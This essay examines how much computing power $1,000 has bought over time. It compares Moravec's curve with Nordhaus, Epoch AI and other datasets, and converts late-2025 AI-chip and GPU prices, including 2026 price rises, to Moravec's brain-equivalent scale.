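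Moravec's broad averages since the war are better supported than his curve. He said computing power per dollar doubled every two years from 1940 to 1980 and every 12 to 18 months after that. Nordhaus's average growth rates are 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980, which work out to doublings every 22 and 13 months.

The acceleration after 1985 is clearer for raw computing speed per dollar than for the computer as a whole, though. Nordhaus cites two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s that adjust prices for quality and find declines of 37 to 38 percent a year, no faster than his own average for 1945 to 1980. He attributes part of the difference between the two measures to the computer's other parts. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the other parts were probably not getting cheaper as quickly.

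Moravec and Nordhaus differ most over the years before 1940. Moravec's chart shows computing power per dollar rising a thousandfold in that period, while in Nordhaus's data the median cost of computing power fell only from $146 per million units in the late nineteenth century to $92 for 1900 to 1939. Inflation can't explain the gap, because prices rose modestly between 1900 and 1940, and correcting for that would make Moravec's gain larger. Wages probably explain some of it, since Nordhaus counts operating costs and Moravec does not. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, a clerk added a column of figures six times as fast with the machine as by hand, so at the same wage the machine could cut the cost of a sum at most sixfold.

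### How independent are the checks?

Nordhaus's study uses Moravec's formula and, for hand calculation, partly his estimates. But Nordhaus and an assistant, Eric Weese, gathered the data on pre-war machines from historical sources, so the finding of slow growth before 1945 doesn't rest only on Moravec's data. The later figures come from US Army surveys of early computers, from Kenneth Knight, and from a list compiled by John McCallum. Nordhaus also checked whether errors had built up where he joined one speed test to another. A colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer, which ran at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the joined index.

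Another widely used dataset, by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, takes most of its figures on computing costs from Moravec, according to AI Impacts. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended it to 2014. Even in their series, computing per dollar grew only about 250-fold in the 48 years before the 1940s, or tenfold every twenty years.

Sandberg and Bostrom worked from McCallum's list, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling about every 20 months. Like Nordhaus, they found a slowdown followed by faster growth, though they placed the slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s. This supports the existence of a slow period, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Nordhaus used McCallum's list for machines up to 2003. Agreement among these studies is better evidence that later researchers read the same records in the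 same way than that the records are right. AI Impacts suggests checking Moravec's data, since so many people have reused it.

### A direct test of the curve

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the claim of faster-than-exponential growth head-on. They took six measures from Koh and Magee, covering storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without cost, and kept only the machines that set records. They then fitted a family of curves:

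y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the curve's position and steepness, and λ (lambda) sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a plain exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when performance would be infinite. λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so they rejected constant exponential growth.

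Nagy and colleagues also tried two other curves: Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of plain exponentials with a single break between them, which is close to what Nordhaus describes around 1944. All three curves fitted about equally well. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the broken line ranked first and the double exponential third, but the differences were too small to settle the matter. Rejecting a straight line therefore doesn't show that growth keeps accelerating. Nagy and colleagues were wary of forecasting with the broken line, because a trend that has broken once may break again. They also warned that a good fit to past data is little guide to the future, where the three curves diverge greatly.

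### A thousandfold gain by 2030?

The LessWrong forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) adds a $270 AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and fits a faster-than-exponential curve by eye. The curve gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. The author projects roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold if computing per dollar keeps doubling every two to three years. The author argues that the slower estimates capture only the graphics-chip era, and that a new technology could return growth to the long-run curve, as earlier ones did.

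Nordhaus's slow decade gives this some support, because a forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous ten years' growth rate would have badly underestimated the next ten. But the post also claims that such forecasts would have been wrong at any point in the past century, by a growing margin. Its argument requires the forecasts to be too low, and one made in 1975 would have been too high. Extending the previous decade's rate would have predicted a 38-fold gain by 1985, while Nordhaus's rate for those years gives about ninefold.

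One commenter on the post pointed to physical limits, since a transistor can't be smaller than an atom and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster. Another commenter noted that Nvidia was reportedly keeping 80 to 90 percent of the sale price of its AI chips as profit, which leaves room for only one large price cut. A third objected that the post's table mixes calculations of different precision and mixes general-purpose speeds with those of specialized circuits.

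The strongest reply came from a former chip designer, who used price records from Wikipedia to time three successive hundredfold gains in computing per dollar. The first took six years (1997 to 2003), the second nine, and the latest eleven. By these figures, the doubling time was getting longer.

The projection's arithmetic is also inconsistent. A thousandfold gain in seven years needs ten doublings, or one every eight and a half months. A doubling time of 0.93 years allows only seven and a half doublings, a gain of less than 200-fold, and Kurzweil's formula, with its shrinking doubling time, gives about 260-fold. The formula also starts too high, with $1,000 buying about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. The best chip in the post's table, Nvidia's H100 running at low precision, provided about 1.3 × 10^14 for the same money, roughly 80 times less. When a commenter questioned the thousandfold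 figure, the author said it was approximate and guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

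## How much computing has $1,000 bought since 1998?

Ordinary processors, the kind Moravec plotted, have fallen far below his line since 2005. Graphics and AI chips have kept improving faster. By the end of 2025, $1,000 in 1997 money bought about 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second on these chips, at 16-bit precision. That exceeds Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain only if one 16-bit operation counts as one of his instructions.

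### Ordinary processors

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's work on the cost of computing to 2022. It matched chip prices in 2021 dollars to processor speeds from the SPEC benchmarks, later versions of the test programs Moravec had used. SPEC tests whole-number and floating-point work separately. For each, a "speed" score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time.

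The paper prints its results as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. A decline of 19.5 a year means the cost of computing fell by 0.195 orders of magnitude, or about 36 percent, each year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so computing per dollar doubled every 0.301/0.195 ≈ 1.5 years.

| Period | Average fall in cost (orders of magnitude a year) | Doubling time, average of four tests | Doubling time, whole-number throughput | Doubling time, whole-number single task |
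|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.195 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 2005–2015 | 0.090 | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 21 years | 5.9 years | 12.5 years |

The 21-year average doubling time depends heavily on the floating-point speed test, on which the cost of computing rose after 2015. Without that test, the average is about eight years. With all four tests, the confidence interval runs from about 12 years to more than 90. The slowdown itself is much more certain, since it is statistically significant on three of the four tests.

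The main cause was the end of Dennard scaling around 2004. Until then, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, so a chip of a given size drew about the same power however many transistors it held. Engineers could add transistors and raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Once that relationship failed, heat limited clock speeds, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help a server that handles many separate requests, but they do little for a program in which each step depends on the one before. Moravec had met the same difficulty with his Connection Machine in 1992.

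Coyle and Hampton also mention the slowing of Moore's law, growing demand for machines with good floating-point performance, and the chip shortages after 2020. The shortages can't fully explain the slowdown, which began before the pandemic.

From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computing fell by about two orders of magnitude, with a drop of nearly three on the throughput tests and just over one on the single-task tests. Moravec's forecast required a drop of six orders of magnitude from 1997. Reaching that by 2030 would take a doubling of computing per dollar every 20 months, or about four orders of magnitude over those 22 years. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated the long-run trend at tenfold every five years, which would have reached the target by 2027, but CPUs kept up that pace only until 2005.

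SPEC scores come mainly from servers, and the prices cover only the chips, so the trend for home computers may be somewhat different. That difference seems unlikely to account for a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

### Graphics and AI chips

A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but machine learning needs the same kind of arithmetic. Since about 2010, researchers have increasingly used graphics processors for machine learning as well.

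The research group Epoch AI compared the prices and peak speeds of 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for 32-bit numbers, a gain of nearly seventyfold in 15 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, often from much smaller samples. Epoch AI's figure was 2.1 years for the processors used to train well-known AI systems and almost three years for the best-value card of each month. Counting only the best-value cards therefore made growth look slower, the opposite of the bias expected in Jurvetson's chart.

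Epoch AI dropped cards from before 2006 because most had no published FLOP/s rating and predated the tools for general computing on graphics chips. The series therefore begins nine years after Moravec's last data point and can't simply be joined to his line.

When Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend in the same data to change in 2015, they found a doubling time of 2.1 years before then and 3.7 years after. They also combined CPUs and graphics chips into one index, but the result depends heavily on how much of the computing each kind of chip does. Computing per dollar doubled about every 16 years after 2015 if graphics chips did 5 percent of all computing by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they did half.

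In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average performance per dollar of 24 kinds of specialized chip used in AI data centers, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. It measured performance in bit-operations, which are a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that can do either 100 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 200 on 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

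On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, which means a doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). This rate is based on only three years of data, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

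However, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, or doubled every 1.7 years.

### Today's hardware on Moravec's chart

Four steps convert Epoch AI's figure for late 2025 to the scale of Moravec's chart:

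- For $1,000: 1.4 × 10^12 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second
- With 16-bit numbers: 1.4 × 10^15 / 16 ≈ 9 × 10^13 operations per second
- In 1997 money: US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so about 1.8 × 10^14
- At one instruction per operation: 180 million MIPS, compared with Moravec's 100 million for the brain

The second step requires choosing how long the numbers should be. Longer numbers are more precise but take more storage and work, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones, as Epoch AI explains in the notes to its hardware database. Dividing by 32 bits instead gives about 9 × 10^13 operations per second in 1997 money, just short of the target. This is the closer comparison with Moravec's chart, because personal computers of the 1990s generally worked with 32-bit numbers. But Moravec allowed only one byte, or 8 bits, for each synapse, so a program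 that does the brain's work may not need such long numbers.

Dividing by 32 also favors the chips, because their peak ratings come from special circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in short formats. Nvidia's H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, can do almost 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers in those circuits. Its ordinary 32-bit units do about 6.7 × 10^13, or 5 × 10^12 per $1,000 of 1997 money, which is a twentieth of Moravec's figure.

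Consumer graphics cards do better on ordinary arithmetic. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 cores. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so at 2.4 billion cycles a second the card reaches about 10^14 operations per second with 32-bit numbers. Its launch price in January 2025 was $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1997 money. If bought at that price, the card matched Moravec's number almost exactly on paper.

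In round numbers, a fast desktop CPU of the mid-2020s might plausibly have 16 cores, cost $650, run at 5 billion cycles a second and complete three instructions per cycle on each core. It would run at 240,000 MIPS, which is about 370,000 MIPS per $1,000, or 740,000 per $1,000 in 1997 money.

| Hardware | Operations per second per $1,000 | In 1997 money | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, late 2025, 16-bit peak | 9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 180% |
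| AI chips, late 2025, 32-bit by division | 4 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 | 90% |
| H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 2.6 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 | 5% |
| RTX 5090 at launch price, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 5 × 10^13 | 10^14 | 100% |
| Desktop CPU, instructions | 4 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^11 | 0.7% |

The growth rates in this section and the previous one provide a rough check on the CPU figure. In 1997, $1,000 bought a personal computer with about 100 MIPS. Doubling every 18 months would have raised that to 400 MIPS by 2000. Multiplying by Coyle and Hampton's gains up to 2022 gives about 40,000 MIPS using the average of their tests, or about 200,000 using the throughput tests. The figure for the example chip is higher, partly because its price excludes the rest of the computer. Moravec's estimate for the brain is at least a hundred times higher than any of these three figures.

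Growth rates explain only about 14 or 15 of the nearly 21 doublings between 100 MIPS in 1997 and the AI chips' 180 million in 2025. CPUs, doubling every 18 months, account for about six by 2006. Epoch AI's rate for graphics processors gives six more by 2021, and its rate for AI chips gives two or three after that. The remaining six or so, a factor of about 64, presumably come from a change in what is measured, from general instructions on a CPU to simple parallel arithmetic on shorter numbers.

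### Operations and instructions

Treating one operation as one instruction is the weakest step in the conversion. Chipmakers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, although a processor can do both with a single instruction. Correcting for this alone cuts the figure for the AI chips from 180 million MIPS to 90 million.

Counting each instruction only once, however many cores it directs, would lower the figures much further. One instruction on Nvidia's chips normally directs 32 cores, so the RTX 5090 would run at only about 1.6 million MIPS. This count understates the work done by the card, and by modern CPUs, which have instructions that act on many numbers together. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the same card, about 2,000 times the rate from counting instructions, or 11 doublings. That rating uses 4-bit numbers and assumes that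 the chip can skip half of the work because the numbers involved are zero.

Grace's conversion turns Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a lower threshold. By that standard, the AI chips reached six times the brain figure, and even the RTX 5090 reached three times that figure at its launch price. But Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the relation behind the conversion to older, mostly conventional computers, and the ratio between the two units changes over time. In their data, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years, a tenfold difference after about two decades.

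Peak ratings also assume that a program keeps all of a chip's units busy. Matrix multiplication can do this because it consists of a huge number of identical steps in a fixed order. Many other programs compare values and then do different things depending on the result. When cores that share an instruction need to take different branches, some have to wait while the others proceed. Cores also wait when memory can't supply numbers fast enough. Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially from its figures. If a program reached 40 percent of the peak, the 1.8 × 10^14 would become about 7 × 10^13.

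How much this matters depends on the program. Moravec based his estimate on edge and motion detection. A program can detect an edge by multiplying the brightness of neighboring points by fixed weights and adding the results, which graphics chips do very well. For this part of the brain's work, one graphics-chip operation may well do as much as one of his instructions, because some of those instructions were used to fetch data and count steps. Graphics chips also suit neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices. For a program with many branches, the CPU row of the table is the better guide.

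### The rest of the computer

Moravec plotted the price of a whole computer, while Epoch AI's prices cover only the AI chip and the card or module that holds it. A working server also needs CPUs, more memory, networking, power supplies and cooling. If these raised the cost by 50%, the figure of 1.8 × 10^14 would fall to 1.2 × 10^14. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to provide about two and a half times the average computing power per dollar, but outside buyers couldn't get it at that price.

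Moravec's chart plots computing power per $1,000, so it can include an H100. But his forecast was about a machine that cost $1,000, and nobody can buy a twenty-sixth of an H100.

Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought a brain-equivalent computer would need 100 terabytes of memory and 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5090, which launched at about $1,000 in 1997 money, has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of the memory he thought necessary.

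Ordinary computer memory is cheaper per gigabyte than a graphics card, but still too expensive to buy 100 terabytes for $1,000 in 1997 money. That would require a price of about two cents a gigabyte, and memory cost a few dollars a gigabyte even before the recent price rises. Disks are much cheaper, but Moravec's ratio of memory to speed assumes that a processor can read through all its memory in about a second, and it can't read disks that fast.

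### Rising prices in 2026

In 2026, $1,000 began to buy less computing. Graphics card prices rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price for a card in each of ten countries. That increase cuts operations per dollar by about a quarter, which cancels roughly a year of progress at Epoch AI's historical rate for graphics processors.

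Prices rose for cheap graphics cards as well as expensive ones. The U.S. price of Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in one month, which put it 68 percent above its launch price. TechSpot treats that jump as an outlier and puts the average across the ten countries at 41 percent above launch. Mears (2026) reported in *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?* that the next model up, the RTX 5060, launched at $299 and cost $449.99 in early November.

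Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) names memory as a main cause. AI companies' demand has driven up its price, and every graphics card needs a good deal of it. The RTX 5090, with more memory than any other card in its series, had already risen from $1,999 to $4,288 by August. By September it had reached $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). The card's speed of about 1.04 × 10^14 operations per second had not changed:

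- At the launch price of $1,999: 5.2 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000
- At $5,090: 2.1 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000

In 1997 dollars, the September figure is about 4 × 10^13, or 40 percent of Moravec's number. The price rise reduced the card's computing power per dollar by about 1.35 doublings, equal to more than three years of progress at the historical rate.

The RTX 5090's price since then is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports third-party sellers asking up to $9,500. In early December, PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* reported that the card's price had fallen almost 15 percent in a month, while that of AMD's much cheaper RX 9060 XT had risen 22.7 percent. A 15 percent cut from $5,090 would only return the RTX 5090 to about its August price.

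Epoch AI's series for data-center chips ends in 2025, so it can't show whether buyers of those chips have faced similar price increases. Consumers may have to wait a while for faster hardware to offset the higher prices, since Tom's Hardware cites rumors that the next generation of graphics cards won't arrive until late 2027 or 2028.
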